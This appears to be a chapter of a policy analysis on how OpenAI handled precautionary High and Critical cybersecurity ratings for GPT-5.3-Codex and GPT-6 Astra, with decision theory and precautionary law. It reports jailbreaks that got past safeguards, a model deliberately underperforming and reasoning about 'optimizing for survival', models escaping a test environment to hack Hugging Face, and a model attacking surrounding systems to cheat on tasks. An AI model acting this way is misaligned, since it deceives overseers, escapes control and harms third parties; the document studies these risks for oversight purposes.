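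## GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra, 2026: the argument applied to cyberattacks

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code for its users. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. In 2025, OpenAI had defended its precautions in biology by saying that it had no definitive evidence of High capability, while Anthropic and Google had said that they could not rule the danger out. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI gave both reasons, saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but was taking precautions "because we cannot rule out the possibility that it may be capable enough".

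Six months later, OpenAI could not rule out that another model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical threshold. This time the company was uncertain for only 25 days before concluding that the model had reached it.

### Three tests that a High model should pass

OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cybersecurity but expected its models' rapid gains to continue (*GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, November 2025). It also rated the next model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High (*GPT-5.2-Codex System Card*). GPT-5.3-Codex differed from both in its results on three tests.

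OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills. The attackers had to find advanced flaws they could exploit, carry an attack through from start to finish, and work consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid discovery. OpenAI matched a test to each skill and set a "canary" threshold on each, a score meant to give warning that a model might be High. Its argument can be set out like this:

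1. A High model would have all three skills, so it would pass all three tests.
2. Earlier models failed at least one test, which was a reason to rate them below High.
3. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three.
4. So the tests cannot rule out that it is High.
5. If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model is High, it should apply the safeguards.

This argument is clearer than the one for ChatGPT agent because it doesn't depend on a trend or on how close earlier models were to the threshold. Its first premise is probably the weakest, because humans carried out the past attacks, and an AI system that can make thousands of attempts might do similar damage without the same mix of skills. If so, failing a test was never good evidence that a model was below High.

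OpenAI called passing all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" to show that a model is High, because the tests are easier than real attacks. The capture-the-flag puzzles test isolated skills. CVE-Bench, a public set of challenges, covers only web applications. OpenAI's Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks, has no defenders to notice and interrupt an attack, and is tidier than a real network.

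A pass is stronger evidence that a model is High when fewer weaker models also pass. If a reviewer starts with a 20 percent chance that a model is High, and every High model passes, then a pass raises that chance to 50 percent when one in four weaker models also passes, but only to 24 percent when four in five do. The earlier models' failures suggest that a pass is informative, but OpenAI did not say what scores counted as passing.

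### How much better GPT-5.3-Codex was

Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, also ran its own challenges. The table gives the main results from both sets of tests.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex (below High) | GPT-5.3-Codex (treated as High) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag puzzles | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench, 34 web-application challenges | 87% | 90% |
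| Cyber Range, 15 simulated operations | 8 solved | 12 solved |
| Irregular: simulated network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading defenses | 52% | 53% |

Most of the evidence for a step up in capability comes from the Cyber Range. GPT-5.3-Codex solved five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed, including three that no earlier model in the comparison had solved, and failed one that GPT-5.2-Codex had solved. If the two models were equally capable and a coin toss decided which one solved each of these six scenarios, a split at least this favorable to the newer model would occur about one time in nine. OpenAI counted a scenario as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. That shows what the model can do at its best, but an attacker trying to stay hidden may not get 16 attempts.

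OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short of High because it lacked "operational consistency". OpenAI's test for consistency was CVE-Bench, on which the new model scored only three points higher, or about one challenge out of 34. Either the passing score fell within that gap or OpenAI also used the Cyber Range to judge consistency, but it did not explain which.

Irregular's results make the change look smaller. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High in cybersecurity, equaled or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in all three groups of challenges, scoring 100, 80 and 53 percent. Irregular ran the models with different supporting software, so the comparison is imperfect. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of longer, multi-stage attacks. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still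 making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours, and used it to find new bugs in real software.

The mixed results fit "cannot rule out" better than a finding that the model was High. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful when he announced that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had declined to draw that conclusion in the system card.

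### What changed for users

The precautionary High rating affected users from the first day. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, automated monitors sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. People who often used the rated model for sensitive security work had to verify their identity to keep its advanced capabilities.

The monitors caught 88.8 percent of the answers they should have caught on the difficult examples OpenAI used to test them, but about three-quarters of the answers they flagged were false alarms. False alarms are a bigger problem in cybersecurity than in biology because a company testing its own defenses may ask for the same help as a criminal.

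The safeguards could also be bypassed. OpenAI's testers found six universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours of work. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. Given up to 200 tries at each request, that jailbreak succeeded on 77.8 percent of a set of forbidden requests. OpenAI decided it did not need to delay the launch over the jailbreaks its own testers had found, partly because users who got past the model's refusals would still face monitoring and bans.

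### The safeguards that OpenAI left out

For High capability in cybersecurity, though not in biology, OpenAI also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before using the model internally on a large scale. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and one with strong hacking skills might break through the controls meant to contain it.

The Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI may have violated SB 53, a California law. Nolan (2026) explained in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that SB 53 had required major AI companies since January to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance, and penalties can reach millions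 of dollars.

OpenAI replied that GPT-5.3-Codex did not require the safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The company conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point and said it had clarified its intention in the system card. A spokesperson said the company was confident it was complying with SB 53.

The disagreement is about two neighboring columns of a table in the framework. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment without mentioning autonomy. In the risk column, OpenAI wrote that "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could bypass its controls might undermine OpenAI's ability to manage all other risks. OpenAI reads the autonomy condition as applying to the safeguards too.

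OpenAI's procedure for choosing safeguards gives that reading some support, because it begins with the plausible ways harm could occur. If the harm requires an autonomous model and the model isn't autonomous, the safeguards have nothing to prevent.

But other parts of the framework fit the Midas Project's reading better. OpenAI lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that can support a safety argument about misalignment. If a company can make that claim in its safeguards report, it should argue there that the model lacks autonomy, not skip the report for that reason. Readers had also taken the requirement at face value before the dispute. The outside review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had called cybersecurity the only category "that triggers safeguards against misalignment". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the text did not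 look ambiguous to him.

On balance, the text supports the Midas Project's position. The practical difference might have been small if OpenAI could have shown in a short report that the model lacked autonomy, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies. It also wrote that its monitoring of internal use did not happen in real time, and so could not prevent harm in the way an adequate report on internal risks would require.

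### Two treatments of doubt in one system card

OpenAI treated uncertainty about hacking as a reason for precaution, but did not do the same for autonomy. It applied safeguards against misuse because it could not show that GPT-5.3-Codex was below High. It did not apply the safeguards against misalignment because it did "not yet have evidence" that the model had long-range autonomy or a tendency to misbehave, even though it lacked a robust test for autonomy.

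There was also some evidence of autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's testers had seen the model work productively for tens of hours. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This evidence makes it hard to rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could have carried out a severe attack alone, though it doesn't show that it could.

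The evidence about the model's intentions was more reassuring, though not entirely. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, found that GPT-5.3-Codex seldom acted deceptively, but that it sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its abilities and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival". When Apollo instructed the model to sabotage AI research tasks, the model averaged 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on inability. OpenAI used such an argument to justify leaving out the safeguards, saying that the model was not autonomous enough to do the harm.

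OpenAI could instead have argued that a precautionary High rating is voluntary, so the company may choose which safeguards to apply. The framework requires safeguards for models that "reach" High capability, and OpenAI had never found that GPT-5.3-Codex did. OpenAI did not make this argument, and it had announced in the card's introduction that it was "activating the associated safeguards." But version 2 of the framework has no rule for precautionary designations, so a law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks may have little to enforce when a company makes such a designation. If courts accepted the defense, a developer might be in a stronger legal position if it never determined whether its model is High.

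### What California did

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex has not been publicly resolved. In February, the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists the case under "Evading the rules" and argues that companies' commitments tend to give way when they conflict with releasing a model.

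The question came up again in July, after OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Fortune (2026) recalled the February dispute and reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment. The incident shows that the danger those safeguards address was real within six months of the dispute. GPT-5.3-Codex did not carry out the attack, however, so the incident does not show that OpenAI was wrong about that model's autonomy.

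California then began a formal investigation of the attack. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September. The state sued on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that the attorney general accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of creating a public nuisance in violation of a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because these claims concern the Hugging Face attack, a ruling for the state may not settle what a precautionary High rating required in February.

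### Astra: from doubt to a finding

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. A Critical model could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) kept to the company's cautious wording.

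OpenAI justified its response by citing its preparations in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold in biology, and wrote, "We are applying the same principle here." The comparison is a little odd, because in June 2025 OpenAI was preparing for future models and had not yet designated any model as High. ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High a month later, is a closer precedent for a model that may already have crossed a threshold.

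OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as High, but it did not say in August that it was treating Astra as Critical. It tightened controls on Astra and left the rating open. The choice of precedent may reflect the consequences of a Critical rating, which under the framework could have required OpenAI to stop developing the model.

By 1 September the doubt was gone. OpenAI wrote that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, and gave three kinds of evidence:

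- On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100 percent. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training.
- OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws in browser software that became public between June and August. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less output to do so. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported.
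- In assessments led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It turned them into working attacks that gave it control it should not have had.

The expert assessments were probably the main reason the doubt became a finding. ExploitBench gives the model the flaw, so even a perfect score cannot show that the model can find unknown flaws. The assessments tested the whole task described in the Critical definition, on real software with strong defenses.

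The published evidence still falls short of the full definition, because it covers only browser software and one operating system, and the threshold requires success in "many" critical systems. OpenAI also paraphrased the threshold in a way that makes it easier to meet. The framework requires the model to work "without human intervention", but OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the finding that Astra could work "without a person guiding each step", which would allow a person to guide some of them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quoted Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research, using almost the same words. Unless OpenAI had unpublished results from other systems, the finding involved some extrapolation, though from much more direct evidence than the company had for any model in biology.

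OpenAI had promised on 7 August to work with government agencies and AI safety organizations to test Astra's capabilities. When it announced the finding, it did not name any outside tester that had confirmed it. However, it was reporting the two new browser flaws to the software's maintainers, who could check whether the flaws were real.

### What changed in the 25 days

The main restrictions on Astra came with the doubt, and some had already eased by the time of the finding.

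| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI said about Astra | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | "Cannot rule out" Critical | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and monitored all Astra activity that used tools |
| 18 August | "May meet" the Critical threshold | Kept many Astra workloads paused and its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | No new rating | Restarted the large training run under new requirements |
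| 1 September | Meets the Critical threshold | Judged its safeguards sufficient for release and limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities |

OpenAI said on 18 August that the Hugging Face attack had also contributed to these delays. After the attack, the company paused training of its latest models for two weeks and separately checked which research tasks could safely resume. Its published accounts do not show how much of the delay doubt about Astra alone would have caused.

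The finding seems to have changed fairly little inside OpenAI. Stricter controls on Astra had applied since 7 August, and the company restarted the large training run four days before it announced that the model was Critical. The finding changed more for outsiders, who learned that OpenAI was preparing to release a model it believed could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

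### The promise to halt development

In version 2 of its framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had worked out which safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but version 2 was still the published text when it called Astra Critical.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on when the duty began. If it began with the formal finding on 1 September, OpenAI could say that it had specified suitable safeguards by then and had no need to stop. If it began when Astra gained the capability, OpenAI's case is weaker, because Astra probably had much of that capability on 7 August, when its first results raised the alarm. On 18 August OpenAI was still defining the new security requirements, and some training and testing of Astra continued in the meantime.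 OpenAI halted only part of the development, though the framework calls for a halt without exceptions.

A reasonable defense of what OpenAI did is that the rule was meant to prevent unsafe development, and that OpenAI paused the work that failed its stricter requirements. But this defense replaces the published rule with a more flexible one. The framework also lacks a general standard for Critical safeguards that outsiders could use to check the result.

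OpenAI instead argued that the safeguards for this model were good enough. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, that gave the models very difficult or impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first, and warned ordinary users that the safeguards might interrupt some legitimate work.

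These results support OpenAI's claim that Astra was safer than its predecessor, but they cannot show that the remaining risk was acceptable, because a Critical model can do more damage when a safeguard fails. Astra still complied with about one request in twelve in the jailbreak tests, so the case for release also depended on monitoring and access controls.

By November OpenAI had moved further towards the flexible approach. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use, and again before public release. The company planned to train its frontier models without live internet access and to rely less on the models' good behavior at the research stage. It also said it was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A review at each stage can delay a dangerous model without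 stopping all work on it, but OpenAI decides how long the delay lasts.

### Why doubt costs more at the Critical level

If OpenAI mistakenly designates a model High, it can still sell the model and train the next one. Precautions at the Critical level interfere with the company's own research. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20 percent to the computing used for the monitored activity.

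In the earlier GPT-5 example, safeguards that cost 5 units and would prevent a loss of 100 were worthwhile if the chance that the model was High exceeded 5 percent. Now suppose that a Critical model could cause a loss of 1,000 units, but halting its development costs 500. A halt is then worthwhile only if the chance that the model is Critical exceeds 50 percent, even though the possible loss is ten times as large.

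OpenAI could lower that figure by finding a less disruptive precaution. If pausing only the riskiest work gives up 50 units and prevents the same loss, it is worthwhile above 5 percent. This is the best argument for what OpenAI did in August. A company whose only options are a full halt or nothing may do nothing until it is fairly sure of the danger, whereas one that can pause part of its work can act on a much weaker suspicion. The argument fails if the partial pause leaves out work that turns out to be dangerous.

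The burden also gives a developer a reason not to admit doubt. OpenAI decides whether it can rule out a capability, and a heavier burden makes it more tempting to accept weak evidence that the model is below the threshold. OpenAI did not obviously do this with Astra, since it announced its doubt within a day of forming it. But it was already restricting its research after the Hugging Face attack, so admitting doubt was less of a burden than it might have been at another time.

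Prolonged uncertainty is also harder to accept when precautions are very disruptive. OpenAI treated GPT-5 models as High in biology for months while repeating that it had no definitive evidence. It could leave the question open because the safeguards were already running. With Astra, each week of uncertainty delayed training and a major release, so OpenAI had a strong reason to investigate quickly.

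### Why OpenAI could settle the question in cybersecurity

OpenAI could also test for cyber capabilities more directly than for biological ones. To find out whether a model can break into a browser, a tester can give it a copy of the browser on an isolated computer and see whether it succeeds. The attack is real, but it harms nobody. The equivalent test with novices and a biological weapon would be unethical, so in biology OpenAI has to rely on proxies.

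Outsiders can also check cyber results without trusting the company's tests. In November, OpenAI rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that researchers had used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classified as high severity. Mozilla had begun releasing fixes. OpenAI also said that the model had helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. These results leave little doubt that the model could help find serious flaws in well-protected software, though they do not prove that it worked without human help.

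Direct testing cannot always settle whether a model meets a cybersecurity threshold, as with GPT-5.3-Codex. A model meets the High definition if it "removes existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, and whether it does depends on criminals and defenders as well as on the model. One part of the definition, automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, is easier to test, but OpenAI's Cyber Range could not settle even that because it did not include such targets with active defenses. With a harder test, OpenAI might have been able to report a finding in February instead of saying it "cannot rule out" High capability.

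Direct tests can show more easily that a model has crossed a threshold than that it has not. If Astra had failed to break into the hardened browser, a more skilled tester or a longer attempt might still have succeeded.

Realistic tests create their own danger. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, so a developer testing whether a model is Critical needs strong containment before it knows the result.

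## Who has to prove what, and how strongly

OpenAI took 25 days to establish that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. When it applied High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, it had not established whether the system was High, and Anthropic and Google acted on similar doubts about their own models. The companies gave different reasons. Where the doubt was about the model they were releasing, though, their arguments had roughly the same form:

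1. The evidence does not settle whether the model is above the threshold.
2. Wrongly treating a model as below the threshold costs more than wrongly treating it as above.
3. So the developer should act as if the model is above the threshold.

A precautionary High designation is a conclusion about what the developer should do, not a claim that the model is above the threshold. Concluding that the model is above the threshold because nobody has shown otherwise would be arguing from ignorance, the fallacy of treating a claim as true because nobody has shown it to be false. An electrician who doesn't know whether a wire is live handles it as if it were, without believing that it is. This is sensible even if the wire turns out to be dead.

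It is a fallacy to treat a precautionary High designation as a finding that the model is High, as Sam Altman did when he announced that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits" High. It is equally mistaken to conclude that a model is below High only because there is no definitive evidence that it is High.

The argument is still incomplete because it compares how bad the two mistakes would be but not how likely they are. If wrongly classifying a model as below High would do ten times as much harm as wrongly classifying it as High, but is a thousand times less likely, the precaution isn't worth taking.

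### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that no evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. He argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we want more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He wondered what probability Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that their first bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had considered the question in that form.

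Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The claim that a model is below High resembles the claim about the drug, because a mistake about either could kill many people.

One objection to Rudner is that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether that is enough. This is appealing in AI because a company that profits from a release would no longer decide how much risk the public bears. However, Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists' choices affect that risk long before they report a probability. Her main example is a study that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978, in which they gave rats dioxin for two years and looked for liver tumors. Pathologists have since re-examined the same slides and counted different numbers of tumors. In 1990, seven of them, convened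 at the paper industry's request, could not agree and settled on majority votes. Calling every borderline growth harmless rather than malignant makes dioxin look safer. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after the 1990 count.

AI testers make similar choices. When OpenAI did more to remove contamination from its protocol test, o3's score fell from above the median expert's to below it. A model also looks more or less dangerous depending on whether testers count refusals as wrong answers, how many attempts they allow, and which experts they compare it with. If a tester reports a 5 percent chance that the model is High, that figure already reflects these choices.

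In Douglas's view, values only help testers decide which errors to guard against more carefully. Wanting a model to be safe is not evidence that it is. Some philosophers accept this role for values only in decisions about how to act, not about what to believe, but a precautionary designation is a decision about how to act, so even they could accept it here.

### The decision rule

A little arithmetic supplies what the argument lacks. Let *p* be the probability that the model is above the threshold. Let *C* be the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, including refused questions and delays. Let *L* be the loss that the safeguards would avert if the model really is above the threshold, minus what the safeguards themselves cost. There are four possible outcomes:

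| | Model is below the threshold | Model is above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Developer treats it as above | Costs *C* | No avoidable loss |
| Developer treats it as below | No avoidable loss | Costs *L* |

On average, treating the model as above costs (1 − *p*) × *C*, and treating it as below costs *p* × *L*. Precaution is therefore the cheaper choice when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

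Suppose *C* is 1 and *L* is 50, so the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent. If a model has a 3 percent chance of being High, the expected loss from releasing it is 1.5 without the safeguards and 0.97 with them, so the developer should apply them. At a 1 percent chance, the expected losses are 0.5 and 0.99, so the developer should not apply them.

The examples about GPT-5 thinking used the simpler formula *C*/*L* because *L* there was the total loss, before subtracting the cost of the safeguards. Both formulas give the same result: if the total loss is 100 and the safeguards cost 5, the net loss is 95, and 5/100 and 5/(5 + 95) are both 5 percent.

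The same rule explains why courts use different standards of proof. If a wrong verdict is equally bad for either side, the court needs to be just over 50 percent sure, which is roughly the civil standard. The English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that makes a wrong conviction ten times as bad as a wrong acquittal, a court should convict only when it is more than 91 percent sure. With dangerous capabilities, wrongly clearing a model is the worse error. When *L* is 50 times *C*, a developer has to be about 98 percent sure that a model is below the capability threshold before it can leave out the safeguards.

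Nobody knows the real values of *C* and *L*, and the threshold changes greatly with them.

| Cost of unnecessary safeguards (*C*) | Loss averted (*L*) | Precaution is worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 50 | 17% |
| 5 | 50 | 9% |
| 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

*L* depends on the size of the possible catastrophe, but it is smaller if few people would attempt an attack, if the safeguards often fail, or if an attacker could use another model. The safeguards on GPT-5 thinking could avert less harm as long as o3 remained available with weaker refusals and about the same tested ability.

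### Why the rule needs a floor of evidence

Many models would exceed a 2 percent threshold. OpenAI described its models as on the cusp of High in February 2025, so it could hardly have been 98 percent sure that deep research or o3 was below that level. Under this rule, it should have applied High safeguards to both, which some critics would welcome, at least for o3. But a nervous reviewer might also give a 2 percent chance of being High to GPT-4o, which beat the average human on virology questions. Hardly any useful model would fall below a threshold of 0.1 percent.

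No existing biology test can distinguish a 1 percent chance that a model is High from a 3 percent chance, even though the two lead to opposite decisions under the rule. Whoever chose the number would in practice make the decision. A reviewer could even settle on 3 percent before running any tests, out of a general unease about AI and biology.

A designation made this way would be very hard to remove. Lowering the chance that a model is above the threshold from 20 percent to 2 percent requires a test result about 12 times as likely from a model below the threshold as from one above it.

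A workable rule therefore needs a second condition, a minimum level of evidence that a model must meet before anyone weighs the consequences. For example, a developer might require that the model pass at least one published test that most models well below the threshold fail. GPT-5.3-Codex would probably have met this condition, because earlier models had failed at least one of the three cybersecurity tests that it passed. GPT-4o's virology score would not have met it, because every model OpenAI plotted beat the human average. GPT-5 thinking would have been borderline.

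If a precautionary designation requires a minimum amount of evidence, a developer might release a dangerous model whose ability the tests missed. The minimum should therefore be much less than proof that the model is above the High threshold.

### How precautionary law sets the floor

Governments faced the same problem in regulating food, chemicals and the environment. The precautionary principle allows them to act against a serious risk before scientists have established it. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The principle leaves open how little evidence is enough, and a government might use an invented health scare to keep out foreign goods.

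The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) requires officials to identify a potentially harmful effect, then have scientists evaluate the risk as completely as possible and state how uncertain the results are. The principle applies only if this evaluation cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Officials may then act without proof of cause and effect, but they may also decide to do nothing, because how much risk is acceptable is a political question.

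Precautionary measures must be proportionate, and they must treat comparable cases alike unless there are objective grounds for a difference. OpenAI would have had trouble meeting the second requirement in August 2025, when it treated GPT-5 thinking, but not o3, as High, unless having safeguards ready counted as an objective ground.

A dispute over animal feed showed how a court applies such conditions. In 1998, the Council of the European Union banned four antibiotics that farmers used to make animals grow faster. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect humans. Pfizer, the only producer of one of the drugs, virginiamycin, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban. Pfizer could cite the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition, which had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country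 that had raised the concern.

The court upheld the ban in September 2002. It ruled that the authorities did not need "conclusive scientific evidence of the reality of the risk" but could not rely on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified" (Segnana 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*). They had to show that a thorough assessment by independent experts had given them sufficient scientific indications of a risk. They could depart from their own committee's opinion only if they gave reasons of at least the same scientific quality.

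The case is also relevant to OpenAI's argument that it treated GPT-5 thinking as High to be ready for later versions. Danish doctors did not yet use the class of antibiotics to which virginiamycin belongs, so the harm in Denmark depended on a possible later change in medical practice. The court still allowed the authorities to protect the drugs' effectiveness. A precaution against a future danger can therefore meet the legal standard. However, the authorities had studies linking virginiamycin itself to resistance, whereas OpenAI was preparing for danger from a model it had not yet built.

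International trade law adds a duty to keep investigating. Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health (the SPS Agreement) lets a country adopt a restriction provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The country must base the restriction on the available information, seek the information needed for a more objective assessment, and review the restriction within a reasonable period. The European Commission takes "provisional" to mean that the restriction lasts until the science improves, not until a fixed date. It also says that a government should not be able to excuse excessive delay by citing tight budgets or political priorities.

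ChatGPT agent's designation would probably meet the standard of evidence in the Pfizer case. OpenAI had tested the model, hired outside experts and published much of what they found, so its concern was more than conjecture. But OpenAI's framework does not include the duty of review for precautionary designations.

These laws limit what governments may do to businesses, and a company can restrict its own product without a court's permission. But a biologist who cannot get an answer loses the same thing whether a government or a company blocked it, so the reasons for requiring evidence and review apply to both.

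### What it takes to prove that a model is too weak

Much of the recent writing on AI safety would put the burden of proof on developers. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, propose that a developer write a safety case arguing that its AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An evaluator, such as a regulator or an industry committee, then decides whether the case is good enough. They also suggest a standard of proof. The chance of catastrophe while the system is in use should be below an agreed figure, for example 0.1 percent, and lower still for the worst outcomes. (This is the chance that a catastrophe happens, so it is not comparable with the 2 percent chance that a model is above a threshold.)

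An inability argument is one kind of safety case. For Clymer and colleagues, it requires the developer to show all of the following:

- If a model fails the chosen test tasks, it cannot carry out the dangerous plans that the tests stand for.
- The model fails those tasks even after the developer trains it to succeed.
- This training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
- The model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even if people modify it.
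- The testers are about as good as real attackers at thinking of ways to cause harm.

A critic needs to refute only one of these claims. By contrast, a tester can show that a model has a capability by having it perform the tasks. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss addressed the second claim directly and gave some support to the third, but could only forecast the fourth.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) lists further ways for such an argument to fail. The argument may be circular because the designers of a test assumed from the start that AI systems lack the ability in question. Or similar tests may turn out to have missed a capability elsewhere, which should reduce a developer's confidence in its own tests.

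Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety to deal with these weaknesses. A developer tests the model on easier versions of a dangerous task, and if the model fails even those, small errors in the testing hardly matter. OpenAI's phrase "on the cusp" can then be read as describing a model that may well be below the threshold but has no margin, so its developer can no longer rely on an inability argument. The same reasoning supports Anthropic's rule, which required ASL-3 unless a model was "sufficiently far" below the threshold.

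Developers sometimes confuse a model that cannot do something with one that refuses to. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example claim that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used", and the example includes training the system to refuse forbidden requests. But refusals cannot support a claim this strong, because further training can remove them, as OpenAI showed with gpt-oss.

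Clymer and colleagues also worry that an evaluator who reads only the developer's argument will not notice what it leaves out. The inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, raised a similar concern about safety cases. Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent experts write an opposing "risk case" and that the evaluator consider it alongside the developer's safety case.

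Placing the burden of proof on a developer achieves little if the developer also decides whether it has met that burden. OpenAI makes this decision itself, using thresholds that it would not share with METR.

### Should developers have to prove that their models are safe?

The best reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they hold the evidence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this point from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in an International Court of Justice case about nuclear tests. He argued that the party threatening irreversible damage should have to disprove the danger, because it may hold most of the relevant information. OpenAI can train a helpful-only version of its model and test it for weeks, while an outside critic usually has only the ordinary product and the published scores.

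The burden of proof also affects developers' incentive to test. A company gains nothing by looking harder if it may release any model that nobody has shown to be dangerous, but it has a reason to develop better tests if it must show that the model is safe. *Taking control* (2023) objects on these grounds that company policies relying on tests for dangerous capabilities "reverse the burden of proof" by letting development continue until the risks have already appeared. *Affirmative safety* (2024) similarly asks for more than "a mere absence of clear evidence of danger," requiring positive evidence that developers understand their systems and have adequate safeguards.

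There may be no way to meet the burden of proving a model safe. *Taking control* concedes that AI experts do not know how to show that an advanced system is safe. Hathcock (2000), in *The Precautionary Principle*, similarly called proof of safety for new foods an "impossible demand". He had an interest in the outcome because he worked for the Council for Responsible Nutrition, an American trade group, but his complaint is serious. If developers could release a model only after proving that it could never help anyone cause harm, the requirement would amount to a ban.

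That objection is much weaker if failing to prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability leads to safeguards instead of a ban. The developer can then show that it has reduced the risk enough, without proving that the model is harmless. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would make developers responsible for showing this and have governments build the expertise to check their claims.

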